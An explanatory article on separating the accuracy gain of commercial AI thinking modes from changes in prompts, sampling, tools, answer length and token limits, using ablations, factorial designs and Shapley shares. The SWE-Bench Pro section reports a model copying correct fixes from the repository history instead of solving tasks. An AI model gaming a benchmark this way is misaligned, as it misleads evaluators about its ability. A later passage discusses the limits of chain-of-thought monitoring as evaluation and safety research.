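# How much of a thinking mode's accuracy gain comes from chain-of-thought reasoning

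## What a commercial thinking mode changes besides the reasoning

A thinking mode is a setting on a commercial AI model that makes the model write out intermediate working, separate from its answer, before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models with some version of it. Models usually score higher on mathematics, science and programming tests with the mode on, and vendors attribute the higher scores to the working. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, attributes the improvement to the scratch work, checking and changes of approach that the mode allows.

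Turning on a commercial thinking mode can change more than the reasoning. It may also change the prompt, the randomness of the output, the space left for the answer, the answer's length and format, hidden computation, tool use, the refusal rate and sometimes the model itself. A higher score with the mode on reflects the combined effect of the reasoning and any such changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

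### Basic terms

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, while top_p and top_k limit it to the more likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses all the text so far to compute the probabilities for the next one.

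Writing down an intermediate result can help because the result is then available for every later step. A chain of thought is intermediate working that a model generates as text before its final answer. Visible working is step-by-step reasoning in the ordinary answer text. In a thinking mode, the chain goes into a separate stream, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. The vendor bills the user for these tokens but usually shows only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing.

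Little more than labels separates the reasoning from the answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how this works in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The model generates a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its reasoning in ordinary words. It then generates a marker for the "final" channel, followed by the answer. A program outside the model sends the two texts to different places.

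An effort setting controls how much work the model does on a request, with named levels such as low, medium and high. In gpt-oss, the setting is one line in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's question) that the model is trained to respond to. A verbosity setting controls the length of the visible answer; OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists it as a separate control from reasoning. Tools are programs that a model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a web search or a code interpreter.

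A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a known way of scoring them, and accuracy is the share of those tasks a model gets right. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest the same, to find out what that component contributes.

### From a prompting trick to a product setting

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved examples before each question from GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. Google's largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the steps. Both runs used the same model weights (learned parameters), always chose the most likely token, and gave the model no tools. Correcting the arithmetic afterwards with a calculator raised the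 56.9% to 58.6%.

The same researchers ran some of the first ablations of the effect on LaMDA, a smaller Google model. Examples with worked steps raised its accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. Its accuracy was 6.4% when the examples had a row of dots in place of the steps, 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, and 5.4% when the model wrote only an equation before the answer. So for that model, on those problems, neither extra tokens nor a reminder of relevant knowledge could account for the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, worked steps lowered accuracy from 3.2% to 1.6%.

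In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before responding, instead of relying on a prompt to elicit one. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 12% (9% in the post's own appendix). This gap of some sixty points, often cited as the gain from reasoning, is between two different models, one of them running at its maximum computation setting. With repeated attempts and a way of choosing among them, o1's score rose by as much as nineteen more points, reaching 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

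DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months later with a published training recipe. Raschka (2026) recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the recipe rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format. The model began to backtrack and correct itself even though the recipe ignored the content of its reasoning.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a thinking mode that users could turn on or off. Developers could also cap the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) described the mode as "the very same model" taking more time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore a hybrid model, with one set of weights trained to answer with or without thinking. Each doubling of the thinking tokens raised its accuracy on maths questions by roughly the same number of percentage points.

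By late 2026, fewer commercial models let users turn thinking off. Recent Claude models use "adaptive" thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and how much, and several, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject any request to turn it off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" effort level for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Google replaced the "Extended Thinking" option in its Gemini app with Low, Medium and High, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026). An evaluator can compare different amounts of thinking on such models, but has no way to compare thinking with no thinking.

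### One maths question, two requests

Anthropic's guide uses the example question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" Suppose an evaluator sends this question to Claude Sonnet 5 twice through the API (the interface programs use to access the model), once with thinking disabled and once with it left on. Sonnet 5 still accepts both settings.

The guide's sample response, from a request to Claude Opus 5.5, shows what a thinking-on run looks like. The summarised thinking applies Euclid's algorithm, dividing and keeping the remainder:

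1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last non-zero remainder, 21, is the answer. The visible response then opens with a heading and sets out the same algorithm again. The thinking-off run has only the visible response, but the model can still write the three divisions there. If it does, both runs contain a chain of thought, and the comparison is between two places to write it. With adaptive thinking, the model may also answer an easy question without thinking first, in which case the thinking-on run has no separate chain of thought.

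The two requests differ before the model generates anything, because Anthropic writes the thinking configuration and the effort level into the prompt. Ronacher reproduces a paragraph that DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models, adds to the prompt at maximum effort to make the model break the problem down completely and test its logic against edge cases. Such an instruction could plausibly improve an answer even if no reasoning tokens followed it.

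Sampling may differ too. GPT-6 models and older Claude models accept a chosen temperature only when thinking is off, so an evaluator who sets it to zero compares near-deterministic output without thinking to randomly sampled output with thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 does not accept non-default sampling settings with thinking on or off, which removes this difference.

Requests with thinking on and off both carry a limit on output tokens, and reasoning tokens count toward it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. A limit of 1,000 would have cut that response off before any of the answer appeared, and a benchmark would have marked it wrong. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. If an evaluator raises the limit only for the thinking-on run, the two runs differ in their token limits as well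 as in thinking mode.

The visible answer can change in length and layout. When Anthropic introduced its effort setting on Claude Opus 4.5, the setting affected all the tokens in a response. According to Anthropic's documentation, low effort produces terse confirmations, while high effort produces plans and detailed summaries. For the divisor question, these changes hardly matter to a human reader, but they can affect an automatic marker that looks for "21" on the last line.

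A thinking mode also adds computation that the user never sees. Every reasoning token takes another pass through the model, so a longer chain means more calculation whether or not its words contribute anything. OpenAI says that the "pro mode" of GPT-5.6 also performs additional model work and returns one final answer, and Raschka reports that the model's "Ultra" level adds four helper agents (subagents) that share the work. Even the thinking text that Claude returns is a summary by a different model, so an evaluator cannot tell from it what the extra tokens did.

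If the model has a code interpreter, it can call a ready-made function instead of working through Euclid's algorithm. Models tend to make more tool calls at higher effort, and on some models, turning reasoning on or off also changes which tool calls an interface will accept. Tools can also let a model write out a chain of thought when thinking is off. Ronacher describes older models that, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and discarded the output.

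A model name is a label that the vendor attaches to a system, and it can cover more than one model. OpenAI discloses that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and Anthropic's guide mentions conversations that pass to another model after a safety filter refuses a request. A question about divisors is unlikely to trigger the filter, but a biology or security benchmark might. If the filter is triggered more often in one run than in the other, the comparison is partly between different models. Anthropic's 2025 assurance about "the very same model" covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users can't directly check the same claim for any closed model.

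Finally, the model may refuse to answer. In OpenAI's tests on one set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, GPT-4o complied with 92.4% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, complied with 97.6%. If a benchmark counts refusals as errors, that difference would look like a difference in ability. Evaluators can also cause refusals, because several recent Claude models may refuse a request that tries to get them to reveal their internal reasoning in the visible answer.

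### Why the source of the gain matters

Buyers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot read. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call such a purchase a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary. They ran eight models at several effort levels on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 model calls on average compared with 5.4.

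Researchers risk crediting longer reasoning with gains that come from something else, such as copied answers. SWE-Bench Pro, one of the four benchmarks, tests whether models can repair real software, and its original environment left the correct repair in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh", the second-highest level. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

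Safety evaluators have a different reason to care where the gain comes from. One proposal for overseeing advanced models is to read their chains of thought for signs of deception or planned harm, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for not training o1's hidden chain to comply with its policies. The proposal is strongest where a model cannot do a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, because the reasoning must then appear in text that a monitor can read. A higher score with thinking on is weak evidence of that dependence if the gain came from tools, repeated attempts or a longer token limit, since the model might then manage the task while writing down little of the relevant reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss", and concluded that monitoring the thinking of its models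 at the time could not support strong arguments about their safety.

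## What the gain from reasoning can mean, and how to calculate it

Suppose a model answers 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly with thinking off and 75% with thinking on. People could cite this 35-point gain as evidence for four claims: that the thinking mode helps, that generating reasoning tokens helps, that the content of the chain of thought helps, or that training the model to reason helps. Each claim needs its own comparison, and these two scores are enough to support only the first.

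### Four claims and the comparisons they need

To show that the mode helps, an evaluator gives the model the same questions with the mode on and off, and lets the rest of the bundle change as it would for a customer. The difference in accuracy is the mode effect. Someone deciding whether to switch the mode on needs to know this number and the price, but not which part of the bundle produced the gain.

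To show that generating reasoning tokens helps, an evaluator has to compare runs with and without them, using the same model, prompt, sampling settings, answer length and tools. If only the thinking-on run had a code interpreter, the interpreter could account for some or all of the gain.

To show that a chain's content helps, an experiment must compare chains of the same length with different text, because the extra computation could help whatever the words are. Extra tokens alone did not help in Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots. However, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, cite a 2024 result by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens helped models on algorithmic tasks, though the models needed special training to use them.

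In their own test, Wang and Reid rewrote models' chains into short and long versions with the same steps, masked the numbers, and had the models finish the problems. The models scored higher with the long versions in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 1 to 4 points. Filler text of the same length produced none of that gain. But the rewritten chains were unlike the models' own writing. In a pilot, the model's own sampling rejected the first token of all 335 long rewrites. The gain from longer supplied text may therefore not carry over to chains that a model generates itself.

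Testing the claim about training requires comparing, under the same settings, two sets of weights that start from the same base model, one with the reasoning training and one without. Switching a hybrid model's thinking on and off doesn't test this, because both runs use weights that have been through the training. Training could even enlarge the mode effect without improving the thinking-on answers, if it lowered the thinking-off score by teaching the model to answer abruptly when thinking is off. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o did not isolate the training either.

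### The mode effect and the reasoning effect

To make these comparisons exact, let Y(r, s, v, t) be the accuracy a model would reach on a benchmark with reasoning r, sampling settings s, verbosity v and tools t. Here r is 1 if the model generates a chain of thought and 0 if it does not, and t is 1 with tools and 0 without. Every combination has a value of Y, even if nobody runs it, and statisticians call these values potential outcomes.

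Let s₁, v₁ and t₁ stand for the other settings as they are with the mode on, and s₀, v₀ and t₀ for the same settings with it off. Then:

Mode effect = Y(1, s₁, v₁, t₁) − Y(0, s₀, v₀, t₀)

Reasoning effect at fixed settings = Y(1, s, v, t) − Y(0, s, v, t)

All four arguments may change in the mode effect, but only r changes in the reasoning effect. The prompt, the hidden computation and the model behind the name can also change, and the four arguments do not cover them. Any difference the evaluator does not control for becomes part of the estimated reasoning effect.

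In causal inference, the second formula is called a controlled direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a 1986 paper in which Robins compared the outcomes of giving and withholding one treatment while everyone received a second. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is its benefit when patients take aspirin as they usually would. Someone deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs to know the drug's effect with aspirin and its effect without it.

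Tool use can play the same role as the aspirin, because models tend to call tools more at higher effort, and the results may change how much the reasoning helps. Pearl points out that a direct effect can depend on the level at which the experimenter holds the other variable, which here is tool use. A reported reasoning effect is therefore incomplete unless it includes the settings, as in "reasoning adds 15 points without tools."

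Even "reasoning on" may cover several treatments, because a chain can be 300 tokens long or 30,000. Epidemiologists have the same problem with surgery, because surgeons differ in skill. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, extended the potential-outcome notation to such cases by recording both the treatment and its version. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) uses the term "compound treatment" for one label that covers many versions.

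VanderWeele and Hernan do not dismiss the overall effect of a compound treatment. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon may care most about the average result across surgeons. Similarly, the mode effect suits a customer who has to take whatever bundle the vendor serves. It carries over less well to other circumstances. For example, if the benchmark run had tools and the customer's product has none, the customer may not see the same gain.

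### Why the number of reasoning tokens is not a setting

The number of reasoning tokens does not appear inside the brackets of Y because it is an outcome, like accuracy, and not a setting the evaluator chooses. The evaluator chooses an effort level or a cap, and the number of tokens the model then generates also depends on the question, the other settings and chance.

Treating the chain length a model chooses as if it were a setting can make reasoning appear to lower accuracy when it actually raises it. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and uses 10,000 on each hard question and gets 50% right. Across the benchmark, longer chains go with lower accuracy because the harder questions get the longer chains. But if limiting the model to 1,000 tokens on the hard questions would lower its accuracy on them to 20%, the extra 9,000 tokens raise accuracy on those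 questions by 30 points.

The same problem arises among repeated attempts at one question. Wang and Reid sampled 25 open-weight models many times per question and found that longer chains came disproportionately from attempts that were going badly. For one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. When they paired chains that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the difference in accuracy nearly vanished. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, the longer chain did 0.5 points worse on average for thirteen independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points better for five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. Because both chains in a pair follow the same plan, this comparison leaves out any benefit of using more tokens to find a better one.

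An evaluator should count every question in the thinking-on run, including those on which a model with adaptive thinking generated no reasoning tokens. Dropping those questions would probably leave a harder set, and the comparison with the thinking-off run would then be unfair unless the evaluator dropped the same questions from both runs. Medical researchers avoid a similar bias with intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in the group to which the trial assigned them, as *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) explains.

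### Four runs with two components

For simplicity, we vary only reasoning and tools, hold sampling and verbosity constant, ignore random error, and shorten the notation to Y(r, t). Suppose the model from the opening example has tools only when thinking is on. Its two scores are then Y(0, 0) = 40% and Y(1, 1) = 75%. Two more runs are needed, one with reasoning but no tools, Y(1, 0), and one with tools but no reasoning, Y(0, 1).

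| | Tools off | Tools on | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Reasoning on | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Gain from reasoning | 15 points | 23 points | |

The mode effect is 75 − 40 = 35 points. Reasoning adds 15 points without tools and 23 with them. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

Interaction = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] = 23 − 15 = 8 points

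Starting from the tools gives the same answer, because 20 − 12 is also 8. The mode effect therefore consists of 15 points from reasoning alone, 12 from tools alone, and 8 that appear only when the model has both. This interaction could arise if reasoning helped the model decide when to run code and notice when the result looked wrong.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology*, a set of reporting guidelines known as STROBE, explains that measuring effects as differences or as ratios leads to different models of how they combine. In the example, reasoning alone multiplies accuracy by 1.375 and tools alone multiply it by 1.3. If the model had both and the two ratios multiplied, its accuracy would be 71.5%, so the surplus on that scale is 3.5 points instead of 8.

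The gain from reasoning can look very different as a ratio than in percentage points. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level maths problems with two prompts, four temperatures, and reasoning on and off. Reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1, while the gain in percentage points rose much less, from 44.9 to 51.3. The ratio rose mainly because correct answers without reasoning fell from seven to three out of 78. With counts that small, a few lucky answers would have changed the ratio a lot.

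### Dividing the 35 points

Reasoning's share of the 35-point mode effect depends on how it is calculated. Removing reasoning from the full system lowers accuracy by 23 points, or 66% of the mode effect, and removing tools lowers it by 20 points, or 57%. These shares add up to 123% because each removal also eliminates the 8 points that need both components. Adding each component on its own to the bare model gives 43% for reasoning and 34% for tools, which leaves 23% unassigned.

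Epidemiologists face a similar arithmetic problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which the fractions of cases attributed to each of two exposures add up to more than the fraction attributed to both together, and states that such sums can exceed 1.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives shares that do add up. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a thinking mode, the players are the components. The evaluator adds them in every possible order, records what each contributes when it arrives, and averages the results. With two components there are only two orders:

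Reasoning: (15 + 23) ÷ 2 = 19 points

Tools: (12 + 20) ÷ 2 = 16 points

The total is 35, and each component receives half of the 8-point interaction. The equal split is a convention. The four scores don't show how to divide those 8 points, because the points appear only when reasoning and tools are both present.

Shapley shares also depend on how the evaluator defines the components. Suppose the "tools" are a search program and a program for opening the pages it finds, and neither is any use without the other. If the evaluator counts them as two components, the share for reasoning falls from 19 points to about 17.7, even though no accuracy score has changed. The share falls because reasoning is now more often added before both tools are present, when it adds only 15 points.

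The right share therefore depends on the purpose. For a developer, the relevant gain from reasoning is 15 points if the product has no tools and 23 points if it already has them. The 19-point figure is useful for summarising many components on one scale, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate whichever number they need.

### Ablations and factorial designs

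Most published ablations start from a full system and remove one component at a time. Psychotherapy researchers call this a dismantling study. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses an influential trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression by Jacobson and colleagues. One group received the full therapy, another received behavioural activation (planning rewarding activities) plus work on negative thoughts, and a third received behavioural activation alone. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation was enough. But every patient had received behavioural activation, so the trial could not show what it achieved. The trial could show only what effect the work on negative thoughts had when added to behavioural activation.

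Tests of AI models have the same limit. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), removing reasoning from a small model that had a search engine and a code interpreter lowered its maths accuracy from 60.5% to 52.3%. Like the 23 points in the worked example, those 8.2 points are the gain from reasoning when tools are present. They don't show how much reasoning would add without tools.

Removing a component can also take away more than the evaluator intends. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) makes this point about agents that answer questions from a database. Ablation assumes that the rest of the agent's environment stays the same, but a tool may be the agent's only view of that environment, and removing it then removes information too. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) separates some of these effects by adding tools in stages. The model runs first without tools, then with only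 the prompt format that tool calls require, then with a dummy tool that does nothing, and finally with real tools. The last step measures what working tools contribute beyond the format and the procedure for calling them.

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. If each component has two levels, K components require 2^K runs, so reasoning and tools require four, and reasoning, sampling, verbosity and tools require 16. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents: planning, tools, memory, reasoning and reflection. "Reasoning" here was an instruction to work in steps, so the experiment did not test a thinking mode. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, tools accounted for 70% of the total Shapley credit, counting negative values as positive. An 8-billion-parameter Llama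 model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions.

A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. This takes fewer runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, describe a design that covers three components in four runs instead of eight. That design can't separate each component's own effect from the interaction between the other two.

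Adding verbosity to the worked example shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose that longer answers add 6 points whenever the model has tools and nothing otherwise. The evaluator makes these four runs:

| Reasoning | Tools | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Long | 40% |
| Off | On | Short | 52% |
| On | Off | Short | 55% |
| On | On | Long | 81% |

The two runs with reasoning average 68% and the two without it average 46%, so reasoning appears to add 22 points. All eight runs would give an average effect of 19 points. The other 3 points come from the 6-point interaction between tools and verbosity, which the standard formula halves. The four scores alone are not enough to detect this error.

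Designers of such experiments try to mix the effects they care about with effects they expect to be negligible, usually interactions among many components, as *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) explains. Watkins and Newbold describe an online therapy trial that tested seven components this way, with 32 combinations instead of 128. Comparing thinking on with thinking off is the extreme case, since it uses only two of 16 combinations and mixes together the effects of reasoning, sampling, verbosity and tools.

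A design can still work when one combination is missing. Suppose that an API rejects short answers when both reasoning and tools are on. Following Pashley and Bind's method, the evaluator can measure the reasoning effect with no tools and short answers, measure it again with tools and long answers, and average the two. In the example, the results are 15 and 23, and their average is the correct 19. This method gives a wrong answer only if there is a three-way interaction among reasoning, tools and answer length.

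### What remains when two runs are missing

Many evaluators have only two scores from the table, 40% with neither component and 75% with both. They lack the scores for reasoning alone and tools alone, and can measure only those that the vendor's settings allow.

Two scores can still limit the possibilities if the evaluator makes an assumption. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, studied what data can reveal about unobserved outcomes when responses to a treatment go in only one direction. Here, the assumption is that adding a component never lowers accuracy. Reasoning alone must then score at least 40%, because it adds reasoning to the bare model. It can score at most 75%, because adding tools to it must not make it worse:

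40 ≤ Y(1, 0) ≤ 75

After subtracting the 40% baseline, the gain from reasoning without tools could be anywhere from 0 to 35 points. It would be 0 if reasoning does nothing without tools, and 35 if reasoning alone produces the whole gain and tools add nothing to it. The two scores are equally consistent with both cases.

Now suppose that the evaluator recovers one run, with reasoning on and tools off, and it scores 55%. Reasoning without tools is then worth exactly 15 points, and this no longer depends on the assumption. The other quantities remain uncertain:

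| Quantity, in points | 40% and 75% known | 55% also known | All four known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effect without tools | 0 to 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Reasoning effect with tools | 0 to 35 | 0 to 35 | 23 |
| Interaction | −35 to 35 | −15 to 20 | 8 |
| Shapley credit for reasoning | 0 to 35 | 7.5 to 25 | 19 |

The assumption that components never hurt is strong. In Liu's experiment, adding planning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on both HotpotQA and the GSM8K maths problems. Those were small effects of prompt instructions on a small model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the tested combinations scored within a quarter of a point of one another on HotpotQA. But Wei and colleagues also found that worked steps lowered the accuracy of their smallest LaMDA model. Without the assumption, reasoning alone could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its effect without tools could be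 anywhere from −40 to 60 points.

Which run to recover first depends on how people will use the model. For a product without tools, the evaluator needs the run with reasoning alone. For a coding agent that always has tools, the run with tools alone is more useful. In this example, it would show that reasoning adds 23 points.

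## Which settings vendors let an evaluator change

Whether an evaluator can make the missing runs depends on the vendor's API, whose rules can differ between models. In late November 2026, an evaluator could make all four runs of the worked example on Claude Sonnet 5, but on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 could make only the two with the thinking mode on.

### Turning thinking off

The table below shows which models still let an evaluator turn thinking off. The Claude and GPT rows are based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's online documentation as of late November 2026. The Gemini rows are based on Google's *Gemini thinking*, which in August 2026 covered the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series but not Gemini 4.

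| Models | Can the evaluator turn thinking off? | Control over the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | No | Effort, low to max |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only thinking before the answer, at high effort or below | Effort, low to max |
| Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Effort, low to max |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes | Effort, low to max |
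| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Token budget |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | No | Effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with effort "none" | Effort |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | Level, low to high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not completely | Level, minimal to high |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Token budget |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with a budget of 0 | Token budget |

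Evaluators cannot turn off thinking in some of the models whose scores attract the most attention, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model.

"Off" also means different things on different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the usual "disabled" value and accepts "between_tools" instead, which stops the model from thinking before it answers. On a benchmark without tools, the response contains only the answer text, as it does on Sonnet 5 with thinking disabled. With tools, the model still writes progress updates before some tool calls, noting what it has found and what it will do next. The evaluator sees a summary of a sentence or two, but the full note goes back into the model's context for later steps. A run with tools on Sonnet 5.5 can therefore contain written intermediate steps even at the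 lowest thinking setting.

Because of the effort limit on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, an evaluator can compare each model with and without thinking at equal effort only up to high. If an evaluator compares Opus 5 thinking at max effort with Opus 5 not thinking at high effort, both the effort level and the thinking change.

Turning thinking off can itself cause errors. Anthropic warns that with thinking disabled, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text or leaves internal tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call if the request also asks for JSON output. A benchmark would probably mark the affected answers wrong, which would make reasoning look more helpful than it is. An evaluator can search the thinking-off answers for stray tags and unexecuted tool calls before attributing the whole accuracy gap to reasoning.

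OpenAI lets evaluators turn thinking off by choosing "none" in the effort setting, but a new version of a model may lack that level. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates GPT-6 Sol to 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. GPT-6 Sol has the "none" level, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not, and neither does GPT-6.2 Sol, which was released in November. An evaluator tracking the effect of thinking mode across these versions could turn thinking off only for GPT-6 Sol.

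On Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, the lowest thinking level, "minimal", is equivalent to no thinking for most requests, but the model may still reason briefly on complex ones. Reasoning probably helps most on those requests, so a comparison with "minimal" could understate reasoning's effect on accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, an evaluator can set the thinking budget to zero, but Google warns in its cloud documentation that "reasoning-style text" may still appear in the answer.

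None of these controls sets an exact length for the chain of thought. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Gemini 2.5 models can go over or under their budget. If a request sets no budget, Gemini 2.5 models think for up to 8,192 tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets as high as 32,768, so a run at the default setting covers only part of the range. Lowering the limit on total output is no substitute for these controls, because it may cut off the answer.

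### What an effort setting changes

When an evaluator can't turn a model's thinking off, they can compare low effort with high effort, but effort can also change the answer text and the number of tool calls. At lower effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call, according to Anthropic's *Effort*.

How much the effort setting changes the length of answers depends on the model. On Fable 5.2, it barely changes the length. On Opus 5, lowering it does not reliably shorten answers, and Anthropic recommends asking for a shorter answer in the prompt. An evaluator therefore has to measure the setting's effect on the model under test.

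The usage record that comes with each response lets an evaluator separate thinking tokens from the rest of the output. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives an example of a response with 348 output tokens, 312 of them thinking tokens. The other 36 are roughly the answer and any tool calls. If that remainder stays about the same from low to high effort, longer answers probably don't explain a higher score. On tasks with tools, the evaluator also needs to count the calls, because the remainder combines them with the answer.

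Claude's effort setting also works with thinking off, which allows a control. On Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, an evaluator can run low and high effort with thinking on and again with it off. For example, going from low to high effort might add 12 points with thinking on and 4 points with it off. The thinking-off runs have no reasoning tokens, so the 4 points must come from something else that effort changes, such as the answers or the tool calls. If those changes also add 4 points with thinking on, the additional thinking accounts for the other 8.

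That last assumption could be wrong. Extra tool calls might help more when the model can think about the results, in which case some of the 8 points would come from the interaction between thinking and tools. Running the same test without tools would remove that possibility.

The same effort level can mean different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic calibrated Sonnet 5.5's effort levels differently from Sonnet 5's, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking on each. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

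Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives prices for one drawing task, a pelican riding a bicycle, at three effort levels:

| Model | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37¢ | 33.85¢ | 63.21¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55¢ | 17.70¢ | 88.71¢ |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. Adjusting for that price difference and ignoring the small cost of the prompt, it used about 35% fewer output tokens at xhigh and about 75% more at max. One drawing per setting is too few to establish these ratios, but it gives reason to doubt a comparison of two models "at max effort" unless the evaluator reports how many tokens each one used.

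### Sampling, forced tool calls and prefilled answers

Several other API settings could help an evaluator hold the rest of the bundle fixed. Token probabilities would show how strongly a model favours its answer over the alternatives. A forced tool call makes the model use a tool even when it otherwise wouldn't. With a prefilled answer, the evaluator writes the opening and the model continues from there. For example, the prefill "The answer is" leaves little room for visible working before the result.

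These were the rules in late November 2026:

| Setting | Models | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top_p, top_k | Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable, Mythos | The API rejects non-default values with thinking on or off |
| | Older Claude models, API versions before 21 October 2026 | Temperature and top_k only with thinking off; top_p between 0.95 and 1 with thinking on |
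| | All Claude models, API versions from 21 October 2026 | The API rejects all three, even at their default values |
| Temperature, top_p, token probabilities | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models | Only with effort "none" |
| Forced tool call | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | The API rejects it |
| | Other Claude models with adaptive thinking | Allowed, but the model does not think before the call |
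| Prefilled answer | Claude 4.6 and later | The API rejects it |
| | Earlier Claude models | Only with thinking off |
| Raw chain of thought | Claude, GPT and Gemini | The API returns a summary or nothing |

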